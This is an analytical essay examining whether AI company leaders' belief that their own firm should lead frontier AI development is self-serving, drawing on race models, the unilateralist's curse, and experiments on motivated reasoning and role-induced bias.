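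The leaders of these companies are in much the same position as the observer. Each can see that four other intelligent, informed people have looked at a similar question and reached the opposite answer. That should make each less confident, but it doesn't show who is mistaken. One of the five may be the best and have excellent grounds for thinking so, although feeling sure isn't one of those grounds.

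A company can reply that it doesn't have to be the best, only better than whoever would take its place. If the replacement would be the worst of the five, the other four can all be right at once. This reply is a good justification for a company's existence but a much weaker one for its winning, because the best of its four rivals might win instead.

The companies may also mean different things by "best". OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* says the safer future is one in which power is broadly distributed. Anthropic puts more weight on careful training, strong safeguards and keeping dangerous capabilities contained. Both could be right by their own standards, but then each is asking the public to accept its standard as well as its record. Evidence about testing could not settle which standard should count.

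Private knowledge doesn't give any one company a stronger case than its rivals. Anthropic's leaders know their own safety work far better than they know OpenAI's, but the reverse is true of OpenAI's leaders. A company has better evidence only if that evidence would look different if the company were no safer than its rivals, and only if the rivals can't produce the same. A ranking by outsiders with equal access to every company would qualify. So might testimony from people who have worked on safety at several of them, or a record of sacrifices for safety that rivals had the chance to make and declined. Anthropic's embedded evaluators, outside testers with employee-like access, can show whether Anthropic keeps its commitments, but not whether it is safer than a company that hasn't let them in.

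Karnofsky says he could give a recruit twenty examples of Anthropic acting more responsibly than its competitors, and he thinks an outsider can judge them from the news. This is the right kind of evidence because it compares companies. But Karnofsky works at Anthropic and would choose the examples himself, and someone at OpenAI could choose twenty different ones that favor OpenAI.

Being in the race is not evidence of good motives. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) models two players competing for a prize that goes almost entirely to the winner. A disaster would hurt both equally whoever caused it, so its size does not affect a player's choice between moving first and waiting. Both players rush, even when rushing leaves them worse off on average, and neither has to think itself safer than the other. An observer could not tell them from two companies racing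 out of a sincere wish to protect the world.

### The race to the top

Even a company that is unlikely to be first might do good by making its rivals more careful. Amodei calls this the race to the top, and describes it as showing that responsible practices are possible and using "market-like forces" to spread them. He has said explicitly that it does not mean building safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI.

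His main example is recruitment. Many people have joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, which he calls X. He asks each of them to tell the companies they turned down that X was the reason. He writes that once a few have done so, the other companies become much more interested in X "almost without fail". Customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect.

Karnofsky describes three ways in which a company can reduce risk by being competitive at the frontier:

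- **It can make safety cheap.** Its staff take a promising idea, find out everything that goes wrong in practice, and fix it until rivals can adopt it without losing ground. His example is Constitutional Classifiers, which make it harder for users to trick a model into giving dangerous help.
- **It can compete on responsibility.** If careful companies attract better staff, others have to become more careful to keep up, and may invent safety measures of their own. This is Amodei's race to the top.
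- **It can inform the world.** A company with powerful and popular models can see how people use them and how they misbehave, and publish what it finds. This helps even if no rival changes anything.

The evidence that these mechanisms work is suggestive but limited. The industry has widely adopted several methods meant to make AI behave better, including reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Karnofsky acknowledges that sceptics reply that such methods spread because they made the products more useful. Amodei's account of recruitment is his own recollection and doesn't show how often rivals would have adopted the practice anyway.

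Both mechanisms also work best for measures that cost little. Karnofsky compares them to a campaign Open Philanthropy funded to get food companies to stop buying eggs from caged hens. The companies gave in quickly because the change was cheap, and he estimates that at least half kept their pledges. Slowing down is expensive for an AI company. A race to the top could therefore improve testing and security at every company while all of them still move too fast. Amodei seems to accept this, since in his November essay he asks for laws to govern the pace of development rather than relying on competition to slow it.

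Amodei admits to a "real tension" in the strategy. A leading company can do more to raise other companies' standards, but being ahead also accelerates the field. He adds in a footnote that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading. He doesn't estimate how much influence Anthropic would keep from second or third place, or from a year behind, and he may not have an estimate. If it would keep most of its influence, the race to the top is a reason to be a serious competitor but not to stay at the front.

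### Whether joining makes the race worse

Whether a careful company does more good than harm by competing depends on the size of each effect. Suppose again that the chance of catastrophe is 20% if a rival builds superintelligence first and 10% if the careful company does, and that the careful company has a one in four chance of being first. Joining the race lowers the overall risk from 20% to 17.5%. If the company's example also makes its rivals slightly safer, so that their figure falls to 18%, the overall risk drops to 16%, four percentage points lower than if the company had stayed out. But if another strong competitor makes everyone hurry, and this adds four points to the risk whoever wins, the gain disappears. These figures are invented, but they show that a company can be twice as safe as its rivals and still do no good by competing with them.

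Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing can be a self-fulfilling prophecy. They first score the outcomes for two competitors according to the view they oppose. Each competitor gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. With these scores, racing is the better choice whatever the other competitor does. They then argue that a mutual race is more dangerous than this view assumes, which lowers its score from 2 to 1, and that racing alone gains less than people expect, which lowers its score from 4 to 3. With the new scores, a competitor gains nothing by racing against one that holds back, and should race only if it expects the other to.

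| The other side | I hold back | I race |
|---|---|---|
| Holds back | 3 | 3 (4 on the view they oppose) |
| Races | 0 | 1 (2 on the view they oppose) |

Only the order of the scores matters. With the revised scores, each side's decision depends on what it expects the other to do. If one side starts racing, the other has a reason to follow, so a company that cites its rivals' speed to justify its own may be partly responsible for how fast they are moving.

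Karnofsky would reply that many of Anthropic's rivals don't believe in the danger and would race regardless, which is why he denies that the race is mainly a failure to coordinate. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't say what a competitor should do if it is certain that its opponent will race regardless. They think such certainty is unrealistic. Both views can be correct about different rivals. Anthropic's restraint might not influence Mark Zuckerberg, who has never shared the fear of catastrophe, but it might influence OpenAI's leaders, who now say they want limits.

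*Anthropic's leading researchers acted as moderate* argues that these researchers have already brought dangerous AI closer twice, first by scaling up the GPT models at OpenAI and then by founding a "safety-first" company that competed on capabilities. It also argues that none of their safety work can make up for the lost time. The piece says it is not a balanced analysis, and it omits the details of the safety research it discounts. Carlsmith weighed the same harms against the useful things that Anthropic is unusually likely to do and judged the company good for the world on balance, though he is less sure of this than he would like to be. He feels worse about the industry when he imagines it without Anthropic. Neither side has measured how much Anthropic sped up its rivals.

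The harm from a faster race also depends on what people would have done with more time. Amodei thinks that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because researchers could learn little about dangerous models from the weak ones available then. He likens studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. If he is right, losing a year in 2023 did little harm to alignment research, but it may have done more harm elsewhere. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that passing laws, reaching treaties and adapting institutions take time, and that better models do little to speed them up. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that racing is likely to promote secrecy, which makes public debate harder, and to obstruct cooperation on safety research.

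### Pressure, and what a lead is for

A company that is better than its rivals today has to stay better while competing with them. Karnofsky calls this "a very thin line to walk" and says he once doubted that any company could do it. He thinks Anthropic has succeeded so far because safety work partly makes up for the effort it takes. Some of the best researchers want to work where people take safety seriously, so the company attracts stronger staff, whose talent lets it put effort into safety. He also thinks a large initial investment can make a safety measure cheap later, as research did for solar power.

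Amodei writes that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or a substantial part of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission, and that it would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely.

Wiblin suggested that in a few years competition might leave Anthropic spending nearly everything on keeping up. Karnofsky called that "a very strong possibility". Some critics think the company has already given in to competition. According to one reader's summary, the post *What could be more topical on the EAF* accuses Anthropic's leaders of breaking or quietly dropping safety commitments, lobbying against strong regulation and adopting a form of governance that is unlikely to hold under real pressure. It advises prospective staff to treat Anthropic like an ordinary frontier company.

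Karnofsky argues that nobody should judge a company by a single promise, because circumstances change and some promises turn out to be unwise. He prefers to look at everything the company has done. That is sensible, but it makes the premise harder to refute, because an observer who weighs dozens of decisions without a fixed standard can nearly always find enough good ones to outweigh the latest bad one.

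Keeping good values is also not enough if the company never uses its lead. A company that is six months ahead can spend those months making its model safer or getting nine months ahead, and only the first reduces the risk. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observe that much safety research consists of testing for danger, and that such tests are of little use to a developer that can't stop when its model fails one. They add that if development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to work with each generation of models. A leader who says "we need the lead so that we can be careful" has to give some of it up eventually. Anthropic has shown that it will give up a little by delaying the training of its next model.

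### What else a company could do

The last premise gets the least attention, perhaps because a company that exists to build AI rarely considers not building it. The alternatives include doing safety research and sharing it freely, campaigning for regulation, and helping governments test other people's models.

Grace built a simple model to compare racing with safety work, and applied it to a situation that seems to favour racing. Two developers, Alice and Bob, divide their effort between capabilities and safety. Bob puts everything into capabilities. AI is fairly safe to begin with, since an unaligned AGI has a 7% chance of causing doom and another 7% chance of locking in a mediocre future. Bob is also somewhat more likely than Alice to waste a good outcome. Alice has a 50% chance of winning if she does no safety work, and is certain to lose if she does only safety work. Half of her safety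 work carries over to Bob's system.

Alice still does best by putting all her effort into safety. She gives up any chance of winning, but she gets Bob halfway to a safe system, and the outcome is better if he wins with those safety measures than if she wins without any. Grace says her models probably aren't very good and that the answer changes with the assumptions. She claims only that a careful developer can't assume racing is best, even against a reckless opponent.

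The most disputable assumption is that Alice can do useful safety research without building frontier AI herself, and that Bob will use it. Karnofsky would say that a company learns how to make safety measures cheap by trying them on the best models, and that rivals copy companies they have to compete with. But he doesn't claim that everyone worried about AI should join a frontier AI company. He says that people at other organisations are doing amazing work, and that he sees no way to a low level of risk unless government policy plays an important part.

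Carlsmith considers the argument that people should push for limits on AI from outside the companies, because the companies have strong incentives to resist them. He thinks limits are extremely important, and that people inside a company can help bring them about by publishing evidence of danger and supporting regulation. He worries, though, that Anthropic is drawing in too much of the talent in AI safety, and admits that he is adding to the problem by joining. If Anthropic looked only at its own hiring, it would count this concentration of talent as a success.

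These defences mostly concern what one more person should do, given that Anthropic already exists. They don't show that Anthropic should be building frontier models. Carlsmith separates the two questions, saying he might be right to work at a company even if it were bad for the world on balance.

### The right to take the risk for everyone

Even if all six premises are true, building the technology might still be wrong. If a company's product has a 10% chance of killing everyone, the risk falls on billions of people who never agreed to it, as well as on the company's staff and shareholders. Grace writes that AI researchers "do not have a moral right to endanger the world". Carlsmith puts the chance that the technology destroys humanity's future in double digits. While announcing that he was about to join an AI company, he wrote that no private company should be in a position to impose such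 a risk on everyone alive.

A company can reply that it is making people safer. If its rivals would impose a 20% risk anyway and the company can lower that to 16%, the public is better off if the company takes part, and most people might agree to it if asked. This reply has some force. A bystander who takes the wheel from a drunk driver still endangers the passengers, but less than the drunk driver did.

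But nobody has asked them. Any company that thinks it is the safest can use the same excuse, and judging by their mission statements, nearly all of them think so. A rule that let anyone endanger the public if they sincerely believed their rivals were worse would therefore forbid very little.

The excuse also applies only while rivals are free to continue. A company that relies on it should therefore want the law to stop everyone, itself included. Carlsmith says he supports the right kind of global ban on developing superintelligence until people understand far better how to do it safely. He had not signed the Future of Life Institute's call for a ban, because it also requires strong public support. He wanted to think through what kind of support, beyond ordinary democratic decisions, a safe technology should need.

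Amodei writes that society must have a say in how people use AI. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026) quotes Altman telling an interviewer, "The right approach is for people to deeply control the future." In these statements, neither man says whether the public may refuse to have superintelligence built at all. If the public can only choose how to use a technology, it has not consented to the danger of creating it.

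### Which premises outsiders can check

Outsiders can investigate whether someone else would build powerful AI anyway. They can study which technologies governments have managed to slow, and how rivals respond when one company holds back. Anthropic's delay is a small test, since anyone can watch whether OpenAI and Google follow it, ignore it or speed up. Outsiders can also partly check whether it matters who builds it, by comparing how often different companies' models misbehave under the same tests, though they can't yet check this for superintelligence.

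It is much harder to find out whether a careful company's influence outweighs the effect of its speeding up AI development, because nobody can observe how the same years would have gone without it. Dated records would still help, because they could show whether rivals moved launches forward after an Anthropic release and whether they adopted a safety practice soon after Anthropic did.

Auditors with equal access to several companies could compare their current safety practices. They couldn't inspect motives in the same way, or find out what a company will do once it has a large lead and impatient investors. The company also largely judges for itself whether it could do more good some other way, and it hasn't tried the alternatives. So outsiders can best check the premises that every company shares. To believe that one particular company should be at the front, they have to rely much more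 on that company's opinion of itself.

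## When a belief counts as self-serving

A belief is self-serving when it benefits the person who holds it and she holds it partly because of the benefit. The head of an AI company gains if other people believe her company should be at the front, and she probably gains from believing it herself, but those gains alone don't make her belief self-serving. Surgeons also gain from believing that surgery works, but most would believe it anyway because they see patients recover.

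A belief is self-serving if the person would hold it less firmly without the benefit, given the same evidence. Nobody can run that experiment on Sam Altman or Dario Amodei, but an accuser still has to show that the benefit strengthens the leader's belief. Evidence that the leader is getting rich isn't enough to show this, though the accuser doesn't have to prove the belief wrong.

A belief can be mostly reasonable and still count as self-serving. Suppose the evidence justifies 60% confidence that a company is the safest, but its chief executive is 80% confident because she wants it to be true. Only the extra 20 percentage points come from her wish.

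### Four explanations that look alike from outside

A leader who says that the world is safer with her company in the lead may honestly believe it, even though the belief benefits her. In that case, she looked at the evidence and would have reached the same conclusion with nothing to gain.

She may instead be making a strategic statement, one meant to influence regulators, recruits or investors, whether or not she believes it.

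Or she may be deceiving herself. Philosophers disagree about almost every aspect of self-deception, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* (2006) gives a minimal description. Some motive or emotion leads a person to adopt and keep a false belief despite evidence against it, and she may behave as if she were partly aware of the truth. The philosopher Alfred Mele argues that she need not intend to deceive herself or ever have believed the truth. On his account, though, the belief must be false, and the evidence she has must favour the opposite conclusion. A self-serving belief can be true and well supported, so self-deception is usually an extreme case of it. (People also deceive themselves into beliefs they hate, as jealous husbands do.)

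The last possibility is a selection effect. People who think it wrong to build powerful AI rarely start AI companies, and those who come to think so tend to leave. The remaining leaders can all be hopeful even if none of them changed their minds because of their position.

An observer who could see everything would expect different signs in each case:

| | In private talk | When new evidence arrives | When nobody is watching |
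|---|---|---|---|
| Self-serving belief | She says the same thing and means it | She accepts good news quickly and looks for faults in bad news | She acts on the belief, but takes more care where a mistake would hurt her |
| Honest belief that pays | She says the same thing and volunteers her doubts | She gives good and bad news the weight each deserves | She acts on the belief even when it costs her |
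| Strategic statement | She may tell people she trusts something else | Her private view changes, but her public line changes only when it stops working | She acts on her private view |
| Self-deception | She says the same thing but avoids the details | She avoids the evidence or explains it away | Her conduct may conflict with her words |
| Selection effect | Each leader is sincere | Each may respond fairly, but those who change their minds leave | Each acts on an honest belief |

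Private remarks are most useful for identifying public statements made for strategic reasons rather than from belief. They can't rule out a self-serving belief, because someone who holds one is sincere and is likely to say the same thing in private. OpenAI's founding emails may show what the founders thought, but not whether they would have thought it if they had less to gain.

Conduct is also hard to interpret. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a student, Ellen, who says she is doing well in biology but never looks at her test results and hurries away when her teacher wants to talk. Her behaviour shows that she doubts what she says. Van Leeuwen (2013), in *Self-Deception*, describes a businesswoman who ignores the signs that her firm will fail and takes out a loan because she believes that business is improving. She risks money on a false belief, so a leader's willingness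 to do the same is good evidence that she is sincere but much weaker evidence that she reasoned well.

An honest belief and a selection effect look almost the same in any one leader. To tell them apart, an observer would have to study people who considered starting an AI company and decided not to.

### How people reach the conclusions they want

Motivated reasoning means searching for and weighing evidence in a way that favours the conclusion one wants. According to the standard account, psychologist Ziva Kunda's *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), a person who wants to believe something searches her memory for facts and rules that support it. She may combine them into a new theory of why it should be true. She accepts the conclusion if she can build a case that would persuade a neutral observer, and often has to give it up if she can't.

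She feels objective throughout. She doesn't notice that she has used only part of what she knows, or that a different wish might have led her to build an equally good case for the opposite view.

In one experiment that Kunda reviews, she and two colleagues led some people to think that extraversion was an advantage and others to think that introversion was. Both natural extraverts and natural introverts rated themselves as more extraverted when they thought extraversion was an advantage, but the extraverts always rated themselves as much more extraverted than the introverts did. In a related experiment, people who had come to see introversion as desirable recalled more times when they had acted introverted. Wanting a trait changed what people remembered and how they saw themselves, but their actual past limited how much.

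By the same reasoning, an executive whose models had failed every safety test would struggle to convince herself that her company was the most careful. An executive with a mixed record could convince herself by remembering the tests her models passed, the research her company published and the launch it postponed. All of that might be true, and her only mistake would be leaving out the rest of the record. A leader's essay can therefore be accurate in every sentence and still result from motivated reasoning, though an honest leader might write the same essay.

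For years, critics of this research argued that people might reach flattering conclusions without any motive to do so, simply because those conclusions fit what they already believed. An executive who has watched her colleagues work hard on safety has good reason to doubt a report that they were careless, and to check it more closely than a favourable one. Kunda found some support for this "cold" explanation when people examined an implausible claim that caffeine was good for them as critically as others examined a threatening claim.

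She still concluded that motives play a part, because explanations that left them out could not account for all the results. For example, people who agree to argue for something they oppose usually move towards it afterwards, but in one experiment they did not when a tranquilliser had suppressed their discomfort. She left open whether a motive does anything more than make people ask themselves a leading question. People who considered whether they were extraverted recalled more extraverted behaviour than people who considered whether they were introverted. Staff who regularly discuss how their company is reducing the danger, and seldom how it is adding to it, could therefore reach flattering answers without wanting to.

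Good intentions don't remove the bias. In another experiment that Kunda cites, telling people to be objective did not stop them from judging unwelcome research more harshly. The bias disappeared when they considered how they would have judged the same study if its results had been the opposite. An Anthropic executive could do something similar by asking what she would think of her company's safety plan if OpenAI had written it.

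### Why questions about AI leave so much room

If people can believe what they want only when they can make a reasonable case for it, their wishes should influence them most on questions where many answers seem reasonable. The claim that a particular company should lead AI development is an extreme example, because nobody has been able to compare what happens when a careful company builds superintelligence with what happens when a careless one does.

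Kunda reports that people are more likely to think themselves above average on traits that can mean many things, such as sensitivity, and that this tendency shrinks when experimenters give them a specific definition. "Responsible" can also mean many things, so OpenAI and Anthropic can each meet their own definition of it.

Vague feedback has a similar effect. In *Self-deception requires vagueness*, Sloman, Fernbach and Hagmayer (2010) ran four experiments in which people followed dots on a screen as fast as they could, after being told that speed was a sign of either high or low intelligence. Participants deceived themselves about what their performance showed when the feedback was vague, but not when it gave exact figures. AI companies have exact scores for many things their models do, but no score for how much their own existence has lowered the risk of catastrophe.

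Feedback about AI's long-term effects will also come late, if it comes at all. In *Motivated Beliefs and Anticipation of Uncertainty Resolution*, Drobner (2020) had people take a quiz resembling an IQ test and estimate their rank in a group of four. He then told some that they would learn their true rank by the end of the session, and the others that they would not. Next, everyone received partly unreliable hints about their rank. People who expected never to find out gave good news more weight than bad news, while people who expected to find out weighted both equally.

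In *Motivated Beliefs & Anticipation of Uncertainty Resolution*, Batmanov and Grigoryeva (2023) reproduced all of this work's results, but several of the main ones lost statistical significance when they left out participants who had made basic errors in revising their estimates. Findings in the wider research also vary. Drobner counts optimistic results in fourteen of fifteen psychology and neuroscience studies, which mostly concerned distant events such as future illness. Eight economics experiments on people's own performance gave mixed results, and two found that people gave bad news more weight.

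If late feedback does matter, the same leader could be realistic about next quarter's revenue, which she will learn within months, and too hopeful about her company's effect on humanity, which she may never learn. The subject of the belief may also matter. *Belief updating* reports an experiment on purely financial questions in which people, on average, revised their beliefs nearly as probability theory requires. A good record of predicting markets is therefore poor evidence that a leader judges her own company fairly.

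None of this proves that any leader has reasoned badly. Honest people can also disagree when data are scarce, and critics whose careers depend on AI companies being reckless can form self-serving beliefs as easily as leaders can.

### What a belief is worth to its holder

*Mindful Economics* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2016) treats beliefs as goods that people value. Some feel good to hold, such as the belief that one is a decent person or that the future will be bright. Others are useful, because confidence helps people persist with a hard project, and people who have convinced themselves are better at convincing others.

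If the head of an AI company believes that her company makes the world safer, that belief can spare her the thought that she is endangering her own children, keep her working, and make her a more persuasive recruiter. These benefits also explain how a strategic statement can become a sincere belief. A former OpenAI board member described that change when she said that Altman could convince himself of his own shifting sales pitches.

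Distorted beliefs lead to worse decisions, but *Optimal Expectations* (Brunnermeier and Parker, 2005) shows why some distortion usually leaves people better off when they enjoy looking forward to a good future. A slightly wrong belief leads to a decision close to the best one, which turns out almost as well, while the pleasure of optimism grows roughly in proportion to the optimism.

Suppose that a leader gains 10 units of benefit from each percentage point of overconfidence, and that the bad decisions it causes do her harm equal to the square of the number of points. One point brings 10 units of benefit and 1 of harm, while five points bring 50 and 25. A sixth point would add 10 units of benefit but 11 of harm, so her overconfidence stops at five points. Bénabou and Tirole say that people usually make this trade-off without being aware of it.

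Only the harm a leader would herself suffer from being wrong limits how far she distorts her beliefs. Bénabou and Tirole discuss the usual example of voters, who can hold mistaken political opinions with little harm to themselves because one vote hardly ever decides an election, although those opinions can harm society. An AI leader has far more influence than a voter, and a catastrophe could kill her too. But if she is sure that someone will build dangerous AI whatever she does, she will think her own mistakes unlikely to change the outcome. That belief is the first premise of the "better us than them" argument, and it makes being wrong about the other premises seem unlikely to hurt her.

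The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example of how the consequences of being wrong affect bias. Josh loves a certain chocolate and doesn't want to believe that exploited farmers produce it, so he needs a lot of evidence before he will. If he worked for a fair-trade organisation, being wrong would damage his credibility, so he would take the same evidence more seriously. Similarly, an AI company that presents itself as careful has a stronger reason to notice faults that outsiders could expose than to notice faults that nobody else will find.

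The value of a belief also depends on what its holder has already invested. Bénabou and Tirole, in *Identity, Dignity, and Taboos*, argue that people do more to protect a belief when information is scarce, or when more wealth or a longer career depends on it. A founder who has spent ten years on the company and whose fortune is in shares she can't easily sell has more to protect than a researcher who joined last month.

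Bénabou and Tirole look for three signs that a belief is motivated rather than an ordinary mistake: the errors tend to suit the person who holds it, intelligence and education don't prevent them, and the person gets angry when challenged. Clever people are sometimes better at explaining away evidence they dislike, so AI leaders' ability doesn't protect them from motivated beliefs. Anger is the least useful sign, because people also get angry when they are accused unfairly.

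### How hopeful people come to run the companies

Leaders can also be too hopeful without any motive affecting their reasoning. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers situations in which any one of several people can start a project that will affect everyone. Even if they all care only about the common good, someone will start harmful projects too often, because a project goes ahead if just one person overestimates its benefits.

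Suppose that 100 people each consider a project whose true value is −1, which means that it does harm. Each person's estimate equals the true value plus an independent random error. The errors follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1. A person starts the project if her estimate is above zero, which requires an error greater than +1. The probability of that is about 16%, so each person has an 84% chance of holding back. The probability that at least one of them starts the project is

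1 − F(−V\*)^N

where V\* is the true value, N is the number of people, and F(x) is the probability that an error is no greater than x. Here F(1) is about 0.84, and 0.84 multiplied by itself 100 times is almost zero. The chance that everyone holds back is about one in 32 million. Even with only four people, someone starts the project about half the time.

The largest of 100 such errors averages about +2.5, so the most hopeful person's estimate is about +1.5, and she sincerely believes a harmful project is very good. About sixteen of the hundred would go ahead, with estimates averaging about +0.5. A journalist who interviewed only those sixteen would find that they all sincerely believed the project was worthwhile.

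People who decide early that a project is bad may never acquire the means to start it. Bostrom and colleagues point out that a vote among those able to act would then be biased towards acting. A survey of the heads of frontier AI companies is biased in the same way.

Selection can also explain why each leader thinks her own company is the best. *Rational Overoptimism (and Other Biases)* (Van den Steen, 2004) shows that when rational people start with different opinions and choose the option that seems most likely to succeed, they tend to choose one whose chances they have overestimated. They also tend to expect to do better than others. If founders choose the approach to safety they trust most, each will think the others chose badly, even if none of them reasoned from self-interest.

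Bostrom and colleagues describe a historical case that closely resembles the argument AI leaders make. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium could produce a bomb and decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, he thought the Germans were probably working on one, so he confided in colleagues and started Britain's atomic bomb project. There is no sign that he hoped to profit, and he later left the Manhattan Project, the American-led effort to build the bomb, after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat.

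Bostrom and colleagues assume in their model that a project is worth the same whoever starts it, but people who argue "better us than them" reject that assumption. The model therefore fits the early decisions to pursue AGI better than the founding of later companies. Still, the founder of a later company has to judge whether the race will go better if she joins it, and those who join will tend to be the ones who overestimated the benefit. AI founders also know one another and read the same essays, so their errors are not independent, and their agreement is less informative than agreement among strangers.

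Someone who knows about the unilateralist's curse can correct for it by requiring stronger grounds before acting. In a version of the model where the project's true value is also uncertain, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1, Bostrom and colleagues calculate that each of two people should act only if her estimate is above 0.54. With four people, the threshold rises to 1. Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that much progress began with mavericks whom most of their contemporaries opposed, but suspect that people remember the successes better than the failures.

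A leader who has never thought of making this correction has made an ordinary mistake. If a leader understands the correction but keeps finding reasons it doesn't apply to her, motivated reasoning is more likely. One cause can also follow the other, as when an honest optimist founds a company and then acquires a fortune that depends on her staying optimistic.

The curse can also obstruct a slowdown. If an agreement needs every company to sign, the leader who thinks worst of it can block it, even if her view is an honest mistake.

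### Hard cases

If a founder held her view before she had any stake in it, the stake can't explain why she first believed it, although the hope of one might. But she may have reached her view honestly in 2015 and protected it from contrary evidence ever since. In that case, it became self-serving when the prospect of what she would lose by giving it up led her to hold it more firmly than the evidence justified. It also matters which belief she held early, since fearing AI is different from believing that her own company should lead.

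Another leader thinks his company is the safest, but would think the same of a rival if he worked there. His belief is probably self-serving if the evidence about both companies would be the same either way. But the change could also have an innocent explanation, since he would know the rival's safety work much better if he worked there, and he might have joined only because he already admired it. The best evidence would come from people who changed employers for reasons unrelated to safety, such as an acquisition. If he would call the rival the safest without believing it, he is making a strategic statement. And if he believes only that some careful company should be at the front, he can hold that view wherever he works.

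The third leader's company really is the safest, but she believes this because she wants to, and she has never seriously compared it with the others. Her belief is self-serving by the definition used here, although on Mele's account she isn't deceiving herself, because the belief is true. Whether her motive should count against what she says is a separate question. Her motive still matters, because she would probably go on believing her company was the safest even if it became careless or a rival became safer.

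## Experiments on how interests shape beliefs

Experimenters can test on a small scale whether people's interests change what they believe. They randomly assign each person to one of two sides, give everyone the same facts, and pay them for accurate answers. If the groups are large enough and their answers still differ, the assigned side must have caused the difference.

### Taking a side before reading the evidence

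*Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1995) reports the best-known of these experiments. The researchers gave pairs of law and public policy students 27 pages of material from a real Texas case, in which a motorcyclist was suing a car driver for $100,000 over a road accident. One student in each pair played the motorcyclist and the other the driver, and both knew they had the same material. Each privately guessed how much a judge had awarded and named a settlement that a neutral person would think fair. Students earned a dollar if their guess was within $5,000 of the judge's award of $30,560.

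The pair then had half an hour to settle. Every five minutes without a deal cost each of them $5,000 in legal fees, and if they never agreed, the judge's figure applied. The sums were small in real money. Autor's (2006) lecture notes, *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*, give the exchange rate as one dollar for every $10,000 in the case.

Some students learned their roles before reading the file. Others learned them just before bargaining, after they had read the file and written down their guesses. When bargaining began, both groups had the same facts and the same reasons to want to win. Yet 28% of the pairs who had known their roles from the start failed to settle, compared with 6% of those who learned them late. Landeo (2014), in *Law and Economics and Tort Litigation Institutions*, adds that students who knew their roles early disagreed more about the judge's award, what was fair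 and which arguments mattered. The design was based on the idea that people find it easier to read information in a biased way than to change an unbiased estimate they have already made.

Most AI leaders resemble the students who learned their roles early. Amodei was worried about superintelligence before he led a company, but he has seen nearly all the evidence about Anthropic and its rivals while running Anthropic.

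*Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers' Judgmental Biases in Client Representation* (Stark and Milyavsky, 2019) describes an earlier experiment on the same case with 80 undergraduates and 80 law students. Those playing the motorcyclist predicted an award $14,527 higher than those playing the driver, and their idea of a fair settlement was $17,709 higher. Each gap was around half of what the judge awarded. Each side also remembered more of the arguments in its own favour.

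Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the 1995 experiment on computers in a laboratory. People who knew their roles early again settled less often, but the effect was much smaller than in the original. A Bayesian analysis mostly favoured no effect over a real one, though Hippel and Hoeppner still call the replication successful. The evidence that two sides will read the same file differently is therefore stronger than the evidence that their disagreement will prevent a settlement.

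In *Egocentric interpretations of fairness*, Thompson and Loewenstein (1992) studied simulated wage talks in which failure to agree led to a costly strike. Strikes lasted longer when the two sides' ideas of fairness were further apart. Giving negotiators more background information about the dispute made them more biased, presumably because they had more facts to choose from. The same may happen at AI companies, which argue about something far more complicated than a wage.

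A study of teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania, reviewed in Babcock and Loewenstein's *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (1997), found the same bias in real negotiators' judgements of fairness. The researchers asked each side which other school districts made a good comparison. Autor points out that the negotiators may have answered strategically, and that the study was not an experiment, since nobody had randomly assigned them to their jobs.

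### Coming to believe one's own arguments

The head of an AI company spends much of her time making the case for it to recruits, investors and governments. Several experiments have tested how arguing a case affects the arguer's own beliefs.

Spamann (2020), in *Lawyers’ Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, used a classroom exercise at two leading American law schools. Over six semesters, 391 students argued a real insider-trading case in groups of three. In each group, one student was randomly assigned to speak for the government, one to speak for the defendant and one to act as a Supreme Court justice. Afterwards, the students anonymously predicted which side would win. Half of those who had spoken for the government predicted that it would win, compared with 20% of those who had spoken for the defendant and 40% of the justices.

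Most of these students had known their role for 40 minutes or less. Students in one semester learned it five days ahead, and their bias was no larger. Men and women were about equally biased and, on average, a little over 70% sure of their predictions.

The gap of 30 percentage points is an average, and Spamann notes that it could arise even if 70% of the students had no bias. An experiment like this can therefore show that taking a side biases people on average, but not that any particular lawyer or chief executive is biased.

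Being assigned a side sways even experienced debaters, not only law students who are still learning not to be carried away by their own case. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022), in *Self-Persuasion*, studied debaters at international competitions, where the organisers decide who argues which side. Debaters came to believe facts that suited their assigned side and grew more confident in its position. An earlier version of the paper (2019) also reports that they became more willing to donate to causes in line with it. The effects were smaller than in laboratory studies, but neither an hour of hearing arguments from both sides nor a tenfold increase in the reward for accuracy removed them.

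Believing what they said may have helped these debaters perform better, but they had nothing else to gain from it. *Persuasion and self persuasion* (Schwardmann and van der Weele, 2020) describes a laboratory experiment that examined this benefit directly. People took an intelligence test and then bet on how well they had done, so misreporting their confidence would cost them money. Those who knew they could earn money by persuading others of their ability became more confident in it. When the experimenters themselves raised or lowered people's confidence, the more confident people were more persuasive. If this holds outside the laboratory, a founder who is about to raise money has a reason to become more confident in her company, and investors will reward her for it.

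### Professionals and advisers who should be neutral

Auditors are meant to check a company's accounts impartially, although the company pays them. In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) gave 139 auditors from one of the four biggest American accounting firms five difficult cases in which the rules did not dictate an answer. Half read that the company whose accounts they were judging had hired them, and the rest read that they were working for an outside investor. The auditors working for the company approved its accounting 29% of the time, compared with 21% for the others. They also valued the company's position somewhat more favourably, but that difference was not statistically significant.

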